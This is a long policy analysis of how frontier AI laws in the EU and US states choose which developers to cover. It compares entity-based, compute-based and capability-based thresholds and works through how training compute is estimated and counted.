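In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law cover large AI developers, regardless of the properties of their individual models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They accept that laws need proxies, but expect training compute to become a worse proxy as developers find other ways to improve their models.

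They also doubt that a law should wait for evidence of a dangerous property. Researchers disagree about what such properties are and how to detect them, and many of these properties would arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. A developer regulated only after finding that its model deceives people would also have a reason not to look for deception.

Their strongest argument is that some risks do not belong to any one model. A developer might let a secret training method leak to a foreign government, which could then build powerful models, or an employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one example, a company has a highly capable agent that knows nothing about creating biological threats and a much weaker model that has this knowledge. A rule that applies to each model separately could miss the danger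 of the agent consulting the weaker model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. Regulators can assess a drug as a product because it rarely becomes riskier after the manufacturer has shipped it. They supervise the bank itself because its product can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's internal processes fail. AI services can also suddenly become dangerous, because the developer keeps updating them and attackers keep looking for weaknesses.

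A company-level rule also avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust existing models and combine them with other software. A law that requires a report for every new model therefore has to specify when an adjusted model counts as new. Under a company-level rule, the developer could report at regular intervals on major capabilities it has discovered in any of its systems.

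The obvious objection to Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is that small developers can build influential models. They acknowledge that it may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those models, though they recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would pose distinctive risks.

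The California report warns about generic measures of company size, so it conflicts less than it seems with the proposal for a test of AI spending. Such a test would cover a developer with few employees and a huge research budget, and it would exclude a retailer that is merely trying out chatbots. It would also count salaries, data, failed experiments and every kind of training, so it would not depend on which technique is producing the most progress.

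A spending threshold cannot identify a developer that achieves a lot with little money. A company that wastes $1 billion would be covered, while a more efficient rival could build a better model for $300 million and not be covered. A compute threshold has the same weakness when the rival also uses less computation.

California, New York and Illinois already combine the two approaches. They use a model's compute to identify a company, then impose some duties that concern the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that such a design could be a sensible intermediate step towards a trigger based entirely on the company.

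### When the measure defines the risk

Beyond the earlier objections about accuracy, Gupta and Reddie argue that a threshold changes what people take the risk to be, because thresholds "operationalize a theory of what risk is". Once a rule counts computation, officials collect figures on computation and companies negotiate over them, while dangers that involve little computation receive less attention. This is a claim about consequential validity, since it concerns what happens after a government adopts the measure.

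Gupta and Reddie's main example is American export policy. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a framework that restricted exports of advanced chips and some trained models, largely according to computing power. Within four months, a new administration announced that it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025, it approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. According to Gupta and Reddie, the government had never defined the "weaponization" it wanted to prevent, so it could relax the rules without having to show that the danger had changed. The sequence fits their argument but does not prove it, because a new administration with different priorities might also have reversed a carefully defined rule.

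Gupta and Reddie also argue that the choice of measure favours some companies over others. If regulation centres on large data centres, the few companies that own them gain influence over which risks regulators discuss and what evidence they see. Compliance also costs smaller laboratories proportionally more. The point about compliance costs is more persuasive for export controls, which can restrict anyone who wants advanced chips, than for a 10^26 cut-off, which does not cover small laboratories.

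The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk in detail, by deaths, damage and types of incident, but uses compute and money to determine which developers it covers. A small specialised model could therefore pose the kind of danger the definition describes without its developer having any duties under the bill.

Supporters of proxies reply that a regulator cannot enforce a standard it cannot measure. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or explained how to verify compliance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that argues for being able to pause AI development, defends compute as an indirect but pragmatic substitute for a risk that is hard to quantify. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and explain, and more predictable for companies.

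Suppose a law required developers of "dangerous models" to file safety reports. A regulator would have to prove that a model was dangerous before it could demand a report, even though the purpose of the report might be to find out whether the model was dangerous. With a compute cut-off, the regulator would have to prove only how much computation the developer used.

This is a good reason to use a countable quantity to decide who must report, but a weaker reason to use one to decide whether a company's precautions are good enough. The FRONTIER Act uses numbers only to decide who must report. Under the Act, independent organisations assess the precautions by judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its remaining catastrophic risk.

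The enforcement argument also does not favour compute over other things a regulator could measure. Gupta and Reddie themselves propose regularly updated tests of whether systems can perform tasks such as designing a toxic molecule or writing a working cyberattack. They want a body independent of the companies to run the tests, and they would include small models. They concede that developers could tailor models to the tests and that choosing the tests would involve disputed values, so their own measure could also come to define the risk.

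### Combining measures

If each measure misses something, a law can use several. Bommasani suggests that thresholds based on both compute and evaluation results might work better than either alone. In the invented example below, a compute cut-off catches 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, a capability test catches 70% and 10%, and their errors are independent. In the last row, the compute cut-off is higher and would by itself catch only 50% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones.

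| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 80% | 20% |
| Test alone | 70% | 10% |
| Compute AND test | 56% | 2% |
| Compute OR test | 94% | 28% |
| Higher compute cut-off OR test | 85% | 14.5% |

Joining the measures with AND nearly eliminates needless coverage but misses 44% of the dangerous models. Joining them with OR misses only 6% but covers more harmless models. Only the last rule does better than compute alone in both columns, so adding a measure may be worthwhile only if legislators also reconsider their existing cut-offs.

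Combining measures helps to the extent that they misclassify different models. California's vetoed SB 1047 combined compute with the cost of that compute, which rise together as long as prices stay the same. The cost test would have kept the law from covering cheaper models as prices fell, but it would have added almost no information about danger. A biology test would add more, because it could identify a specialised model that used little compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a design of this kind, with one threshold for general capabilities and others for specific risks, any of which would bring a system into scope.

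Each additional measure makes the law harder to apply, because it needs its own definition, as revenue and AI spending do in the FRONTIER Act, and its cut-off creates another boundary to dispute. A long enough list of measures becomes a case-by-case standard. For example, Annex XIII of the AI Act lists seven criteria without weights, so a provider below 10^25 FLOP cannot calculate whether the Commission will designate its model.

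Combining a compute cut-off with a test score also affects when developers learn whether they are covered. If a rule requires both high compute and a high score, a developer using little compute knows at once that it is exempt, but one using a lot has to train and test its model to find out, which is too late for duties that should apply during training. If either is enough, a developer using a lot of compute knows in advance that it is covered. But developers using little compute have to test their models to find out whether they are exempt, and sparing them that expense is one of the main reasons for having a compute cut-off.

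## How is training compute counted?

Developers estimate the number of operations in a training run rather than counting each one. They base the estimate either on the model's design and the amount of training data, or on the chips they used and how long the chips ran. They also have to decide which work counts as training, and that decision can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold, even when the arithmetic is exact.

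### Counting from the model's design

A dense language model uses all of its parameters on every token. For a model of this kind, the standard estimate is:

```
training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N = number of parameters
D = number of training tokens
```

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token by multiplying each parameter by an input and adding the result to a running total, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. One calculation traces the error back through the model's layers, and another finds how much each parameter contributed to it. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so together they add four, for a total of six.

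Developers sometimes freeze some parameters while they train the rest. The program can then skip the last calculation for the frozen parameters, so their multiplier falls to four. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service. Heim and Koessler published a different paper with the same title in 2024.

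Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

```
6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25
```

The model is therefore above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and below the American states' threshold of 10^26. The formula leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues report a figure of 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. The simple formula's result is only about 6% lower, because very long texts made up only about 5% of the training.

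DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many specialised parts. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

```
active parameters:  6 × (37 × 10^9)  × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24
all parameters:     6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25
```

The smaller figure is correct because inactive parameters take part in no operations. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore below both thresholds. Using the total number of parameters would overstate its compute by a factor of 18 and place it well above 10^25. This mistake is easy to make because the formula in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses the total, but the Commission offers that formula only for some dense models.

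### Counting from the chips

The hardware method needs no information about the model:

```
training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation
```

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can do in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice. According to Erben and colleagues, utilisation is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend part of their time moving data through memory or waiting for earlier calculations to finish.

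The European Commission gives the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. It assumes a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and a utilisation of 50%:

```
200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23
```

This is just above 10^23, the Commission's guide figure for a general-purpose model. At 45% utilisation, the result would be just below that figure.

The method can also check the figure for Llama. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the chips would need a little over two months to carry out 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months that large training runs usually take.

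The two methods do not always agree so well. Erben and colleagues report that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models with both estimates. The hardware method includes everything the chips did, but it cannot separate one technique from another, and it leaves out work done by another company's model that the developer paid to use. The design method can assign operations to each stage of training, but it requires developers to disclose the size of the model and its dataset, which they often keep secret.

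Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, but want developers to report both estimates and average them. The type of average can determine whether a model falls above or below a threshold. The study's main text recommends the geometric mean, while its annex recommends the harmonic mean. If the two estimates were 0.85 × 10^25 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean just below.

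The European Commission lets providers use any method, rather than requiring double reporting, if in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions. If a provider reports 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be anything from 0.56 to 1.04 × 10^25, so the model might be above the 10^25 threshold. Any reported figure between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^25 leaves the same doubt about which side of the threshold the model is on. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are far enough from the threshold that a 30% error would not change which side they are on.

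### What belongs in the total

Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. The European Commission starts from the broader principle that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, then lists exceptions. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has only one sentence on the subject.

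| Type of work | JRC study | Commission guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations on less precise numbers | Count in full | Count in full | Integer and floating-point operations both count |
| Failed and exploratory runs | Exclude | Exclude | Not mentioned |
| The developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Include | Include | Include |
| Generating synthetic data | Exclude if other models could use the data | Include unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
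| Training the larger model used in distillation | Exclude | Exclude | Not mentioned |
| Training models that the developer then merges | Include, but count a shared base once | Include | Not mentioned |

Neither the JRC study nor the Commission's guidelines are binding. The study gives the views of outside experts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

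#### Number formats

A computer can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Halving the bits makes each number less precise but typically lets a chip do twice as many operations per second. Erben and colleagues count all operations equally, whatever their format, because a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. The format still affects the hardware estimate, because a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers but uses the 16-bit peak speed from the chip's data sheet will report about half the true total.

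Training compute is harder to count for some experimental designs, such as BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit parameters. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models. A BitNet model with as many parameters and training tokens as Llama 3.1 405B would then have a count of about 10^24 instead of 3.8 × 10^25. But they derive the 0.16 from energy savings, which conflicts with their own rule that every operation counts equally, regardless of the resources it uses. The argument for a lower count is also weaker under SB 53, which counts integer operations too, than under the AI Act, which mentions only floating-point ones.

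#### Failed and exploratory runs

A company may train many small models to find the best training recipe before the main run. Erben and colleagues compare the lessons from these small models to insights from earlier research, which nobody would add to a model's total. The European Commission likewise excludes compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans. It also excludes safety testing, so developers have no reason to test less to keep their count down.

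SB 53 refers to "the original training run", which suggests that separate experiments do not count, but the law does not say so.

#### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

All three texts count the developer's own later training. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main run as work on the same model, even after release. A provider that uses 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP on the main run and another 0.2 × 10^25 on improvements a year later crosses the 10^25 threshold and has to notify the Commission. SB 53 includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" but does not define "material".

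Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers added only about 1% to the compute used in the main training run. Reinforcement learning can add much more. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training reinforces whatever worked. Producing the attempts uses compute, as does learning from them, but 6 × N × D covers only the learning.

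AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go, is an extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training operations would miss more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would include the search operations in training compute, because the positions the search produced depended on what the system had learned so far and would have been much less useful for training a different system.

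They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. This would save paperwork, but a developer could then report 0.9 × 10^25 for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25. A 20% share is also not always minor. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, used about 20% of its compute after the main run, according to a 2025 estimate that the study cites.

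#### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are training examples that another model has written. Counting the compute used to generate them can push a model over a threshold. Suppose a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which are synthetic. To get those, it had a second model with 200 billion parameters generate 10 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for training on a token.

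```
training run            6 × (1 × 10^11) × (15 × 10^12) = 9.0 × 10^24
writing kept tokens     2 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^12)  = 0.4 × 10^24
writing discarded ones  2 × (2 × 10^11) × (9 × 10^12)  = 3.6 × 10^24
```

| Inclusion rule | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training run only (JRC study) | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Training run and kept tokens | 9.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Training run and all written tokens (Commission, private data) | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |

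The model is identical in all three rows. Under the European Commission's rule, the discarded tokens count because the company had to generate them to find the good ones. If the company published the data, the total would drop back to 9.0 × 10^24, because the Commission excludes public synthetic data. It does so because developers may not be able to distinguish such data from other public data.

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because such data are useful for training many models, much like a human-written dataset. They also worry about treating a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys them. The Commission's rule depends on whether the data are public, regardless of who generated them, but a buyer may not know how many samples the seller discarded. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the Commission's approach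 is closer to the AI Act, whose explanatory text names synthetic data generation as something to count.

The Commission uses this broad count, which it calls cumulative training compute, to decide whether a model is above 10^25. For the lower guide figure of 10^23, it counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. The company in the example therefore has two correct totals for one model, 9.0 × 10^24 for the lower tier and 1.3 × 10^25 for the upper one.

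#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less compute of its own. Both European documents exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues would count the compute the teacher uses to generate answers for the student if those answers include detailed probabilities rather than ordinary text. The European Commission does not address this compute separately, but its rule on private synthetic data suggests that it should be counted.

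A student model trained with 10^24 operations could therefore stay below every frontier threshold even if its teacher model took 10^26. The first version of New York's law closed this gap by also covering models that a developer made by distilling a frontier model, including by training on the larger model's output, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendment removed this provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A distilled model now counts as a frontier model in New York only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

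#### Merged models

Developers can also combine several trained models into one, for example by averaging their parameters. Suppose two models started from the same base, which took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each then received another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Counting the base twice would give 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count it once, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The European Commission includes the compute used to train the combined parameters but does not explain how to count a shared base.

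Erben and colleagues use a different rule when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from existing models. In their example, a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train. The total is 10^26 FLOP, but they would count only the largest model's compute, which here is 10^25, because combining models mostly draws on abilities the models already have. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, and would reconsider it if that happened. The Commission's guidelines suggest counting the total, since they include the compute used to train any existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model.

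### When another company modifies the model

Many companies download or license a model and train it further for their own purposes. If every such change made a company the provider of a new model, thousands of small businesses would have the duties of a model developer. The European Commission therefore treats a company as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it uses a one-third rule:

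```
modifier becomes a provider if
compute of the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original
```

A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 10^25 FLOP to modify it, as much as the EU's threshold for an entire model, without becoming a provider under this rule. For DeepSeek-V3, the limit is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission made the limit relative because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute when the model is larger. A fixed limit would let companies make much bigger changes to small models than to large ones.

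If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the limit becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. Since most models with systemic risk were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a modifier usually faces a stricter limit when it lacks this information.

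The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company whose modification passes the limit has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the company takes on the upper tier's duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently pass the limit and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

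The rule's weakness is that a modification can change a model a great deal while using less than a third of the original model's compute. If DeepSeek-R1 used 20% of its compute after the main training run, that later work took a quarter as much compute as the main run. A company that did the same to someone else's model would stay under the limit, even though Erben and colleagues describe the resulting gain in reasoning as disproportionately large. The Commission could still treat the company as a provider, because the one-third figure is only a guide to whether the change is significant.

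The count also depends on who does the training. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and is then trained for another 2 × 10^24. If the original provider does the extra training, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the 10^25 threshold. Extra training by another company does not count towards the original provider's total, and under the one-third rule that company does not become a provider, because it added only 22% of the original compute. The same model could then be on the market without anyone having the upper tier's duties, unless the Commission intervenes.

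California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed number instead. According to a California State Assembly analysis, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. That is nearly a third of the compute for a 10^26 model but 3% for a 10^27 model, so the threshold would have become stricter relative to the original model's compute as models grew. Under the EU's rule, the limit for a model of 10^27 FLOP is more than 3 × 10^26.

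SB 53 has no separate test for developers who modify another developer's model. It defines a frontier developer by the compute the developer has used or intends to use. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and another modifies it using 0.5 × 10^26 more. The modified model is a frontier model in California, but the second company appears not to be a frontier developer, because it used only 0.5 × 10^26 operations itself. In the EU, the second company would become the provider of a model with systemic risk, because its addition is 42% of the original compute.

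## How well does training compute predict capability and risk?

An accurate count of training compute helps a regulator only if models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous. This depends on two claims, that compute predicts capability and that capability predicts harm. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the other. For example, if models trained with ten times more compute get better marks in university exams, that is evidence that compute predicts capability, but it doesn't show whether those models will hurt anyone.

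Two papers from 2024 take opposing positions on compute thresholds. Some of the evidence in both is now dated because developers now train models much more heavily to solve problems step by step, and these newer models often compute for a long time before answering.

### The case for compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute is the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight. They base this on six features of compute, most importantly that it tracks risk. Their argument for this link starts with scaling laws, which relate training compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, either through misuse or by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. People also use capable models more widely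 and rely on them more, so a failure harms more people.

The other five features make compute practical to regulate. Developers can calculate it with little effort and estimate it before training. They cannot easily reduce it without making the model less capable. Outsiders can verify it. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a rule based on it exempts developers with little money.

Most of these practical features would remain even if compute were unrelated to risk. The electricity a training run uses is also measurable, predictable and expensive. Resistance to evasion is the exception, because cutting compute makes a model safer only if risk depends on compute.

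Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm, so they would use it to select models for scrutiny but generally not to decide which safeguards a model needs. If two companies each train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, both should notify the regulator and test their models. If the tests show that only one model can help someone make a biological weapon, only that model needs strict controls on biology questions. Heim and Koessler would rely partly on other laws to cover dangerous models trained with little compute.

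### Smaller models that beat larger ones

Hooker (2024) concludes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds in their current form are shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. At the time, no model in public use exceeded 10^26.

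Hooker's main evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion) and Command R (35 billion) all easily outperformed Falcon 180B (180 billion). Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. She also plots about two years of entries to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models by test scores. Over that time, the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters improved rapidly and overtook more and more of the larger ones.

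Hooker attributes much of this progress to better methods. Developers removed duplicates from their training data, threw out unhelpful examples and gave priority to useful ones, which let models learn as much from fewer operations. After the main training run, they also fine-tuned models to follow instructions.

These examples compare parameters, but the legal thresholds are based on training operations. Developers trained the newer small models on far more text, which raises the number of operations. The formula 6 × N × D gives the approximate number for three of the models.

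| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama-3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |

Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon with less than a twentieth of its parameters and about a fifth of its training compute, so the gap in compute was smaller than the gap in parameters. Llama-3 8B also has less than a twentieth of BLOOM's parameters, but it took nearly twice as much compute to train. If compute is a good guide to capability, it should therefore outperform BLOOM.

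The better-performing models in Hooker's examples are also newer than the models they outperform, and all three models in the table were trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Her examples are therefore good evidence that training methods improve quickly, but weaker evidence about how well compute predicts the relative capability of the largest models of a single year.

### Models of the same period and of different periods

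Compute predicts capability best when little else varies. Meta trained the three Llama 3.1 models with similar methods on about 15 trillion tokens each, so their training compute differs mainly because the models differ in size. The table gives their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 69% |
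| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 87% |

Scores rose with each increase in compute. The last gain was small, partly because a model that already scores 84% has little room to improve on this exam.

Compute is a poorer guide for comparing models from different developers. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B, matched it on MMLU and beat it on tests of mathematics and programming. Yet it took only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama. The EU's cut-off of 10^25 FLOP puts Llama in the upper tier but leaves out DeepSeek-V3, the stronger model, unless the Commission designates it.

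A simple model of capability shows when such reversals happen. Let C be a model's training compute and E its developer's efficiency, meaning the capability gained per operation. Their product is called effective compute. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

```
effective compute = C × E

model A is more capable than model B if
C_A × E_A > C_B × E_B
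that is,   C_A / C_B > E_B / E_A
```

Of two models, the one trained with more compute is more capable unless the other was trained efficiently enough to make up the difference. If the most efficient developer gets ten times as much from each operation as the least efficient, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is more capable than any model trained with less than 10^25, but it may be less capable than a rival's model trained with 2 × 10^25. A university model trained with 10^22 FLOP could match the 10^26 FLOP model only if the university were 10,000 times as efficient as that model's developer.

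Compute therefore works well for excluding the thousands of models far below the frontier but poorly for sorting models within a factor of ten of the cut-off. The formula also treats capability as a single quantity, although a model's ability varies by task. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts produced in February 2026, found that leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at some simpler ones, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). A single count of operations cannot show whether a model is ahead in programming but behind in biology.

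### What rising efficiency does to a fixed cut-off

Heim and Koessler (2024) and Hooker (2024) both accept that, as efficiency rises, a given amount of compute produces more capability each year. Heim and Koessler expect this to weaken the link between a cut-off and a level of risk gradually, while Hooker thinks the relationship changes so fast that any fixed number is likely to fail.

The disagreement is partly about how quickly progress reduces the compute needed to match a given model. The table shows how much compute it would take, after three years of progress at three assumed rates, to match a model that originally needed 10^26 FLOP. The rates were chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

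| Compute needed for the same capability halves every | Gain over three years | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 64 times | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 12 months | 8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 24 months | 2.8 times | 3.5 × 10^25 |

At the middle rate, after three years of progress, a model trained with just above the EU cut-off's compute could do what once required the American cut-off's compute. At the slowest rate, a developer would still need about a third of the original compute to reach the same capability.

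Comparisons between individual models cannot establish how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. If the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B were entirely the result of five months' progress, the compute requirement would have halved about every six weeks. The same calculation for Llama-3 8B and Falcon 180B gives about three months. Both estimates are probably much faster than the general trend, because each compares a very efficient model with a less efficient one. A fair estimate would compare the most efficient models of each period on the same tests, but developers often keep the necessary figures secret. The rate may also differ between tasks. Better programming data could make a model much better at hacking without improving its chemistry, so an average over general tests could mislead a regulator worried about one specific danger.

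In 2024, Heim and Koessler reported that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. As training runs grow, more models exceed a fixed cut-off and become covered by the law. Gains in efficiency also make models just below the cut-off more capable, but those models remain uncovered. A regulator who only counts the models above the cut-off would therefore notice the larger runs and miss the gains in efficiency.

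A measure of the trained model can take efficiency into account. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI shared the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to understand progress. A base model has completed its main training run but hasn't been fine-tuned, and its perplexity is lower the better it predicts text. If a developer finds a way for a model to learn more from the same amount of training compute, perplexity falls. But base-model perplexity doesn't reflect anything the developer does to the model afterwards, which is an increasingly important part of training.

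### Computation spent on reinforcement learning

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the main training run, known as pre-training, for three reasons. The scaling laws they relied on describe pre-training compute, so they saw no empirical basis for a rule that adds later training to it. Fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. And developers fine-tune the same model many times, so a regulator would have to measure it repeatedly.

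Later training can now be too large to ignore; it made up about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's training compute. Counting only pre-training could therefore put a model below a cut-off that its total compute exceeds. The EU's guidelines and California's law avoid this error by including the developer's own reinforcement learning.

The first of the three reasons still applies, though, because a combined total counts an operation in pre-training the same as one in reinforcement learning, and the two may not be equivalent. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text of every kind. Reinforcement learning works especially well on tasks that a program can check automatically, such as solving equations or writing code that has to run. Two models with the same total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer if one developer used 1% of the total for reinforcement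 learning and the other used 40%.

Later improvements can also make a model much more capable while using very little compute. Heim and Koessler cite gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, and Pistillo and colleagues give a similar range. If fine-tuning produces such a gain using 1% of the original training compute, including it barely changes the compute total, which still badly understates the model's capability.

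### Computation after training

Developers can also make a model more capable without training it further, by having it use more computation each time it answers. This is called inference scaling. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* described a shift towards systems that benefit from this technique in June 2025, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The International AI Safety Report attributes some of the past year's gains to inference scaling.

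The extra computation can be enormous for one answer and still tiny beside the training run. A dense model with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^11 operations to write a token:

```
short answer, 1,000 tokens:
(2 × 10^11) × 1,000           = 2 × 10^14

100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each:
(2 × 10^11) × 100 × 100,000   = 2 × 10^18
```

The hard problem gets 10,000 times as much computation as the easy one. If the model took 10^25 FLOP to train, its users would have to pose five million such problems before answering them took as much computation as training did. An attacker with one valuable target therefore needs far less money than a company that trains a frontier model.

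Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise. An attacker knows at once whether a program has broken into a server, so a model that usually fails is still useful. Someone who asks a model for a new toxin may have no safe way to find out which of 100 suggestions works. Inference scaling may therefore weaken training compute as a predictor of cyber capability more than as a predictor of biological capability.

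*Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of actual systems. The paper also describes two other ways for capability to move beyond the training run. A developer can place a model in a program that gives it tools and lasting memory, or compress it to run on consumer hardware.

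No training-compute threshold counts the computing power a model uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* found no duty tied to this computing power in the AI Act, the revoked Executive Order 14110 or the UK's non-statutory code of practice. California's definition of a frontier model, which New York and Illinois share, refers only to computing power used in training, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. A company could run its model for an hour on a question instead of a minute without changing the model's legal classification.

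Training still matters, because extra computation when a model is run builds on the abilities it gained in training. But the same amount of training compute now corresponds to a range of capabilities, and where the model performs in that range depends partly on how much computation the user gives it.

### Frontier models below 10^26

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic knows how much compute it used, which outsiders usually have to estimate. If the statement is right, the cut-off in the American state laws excludes some of the most capable models of 2026.

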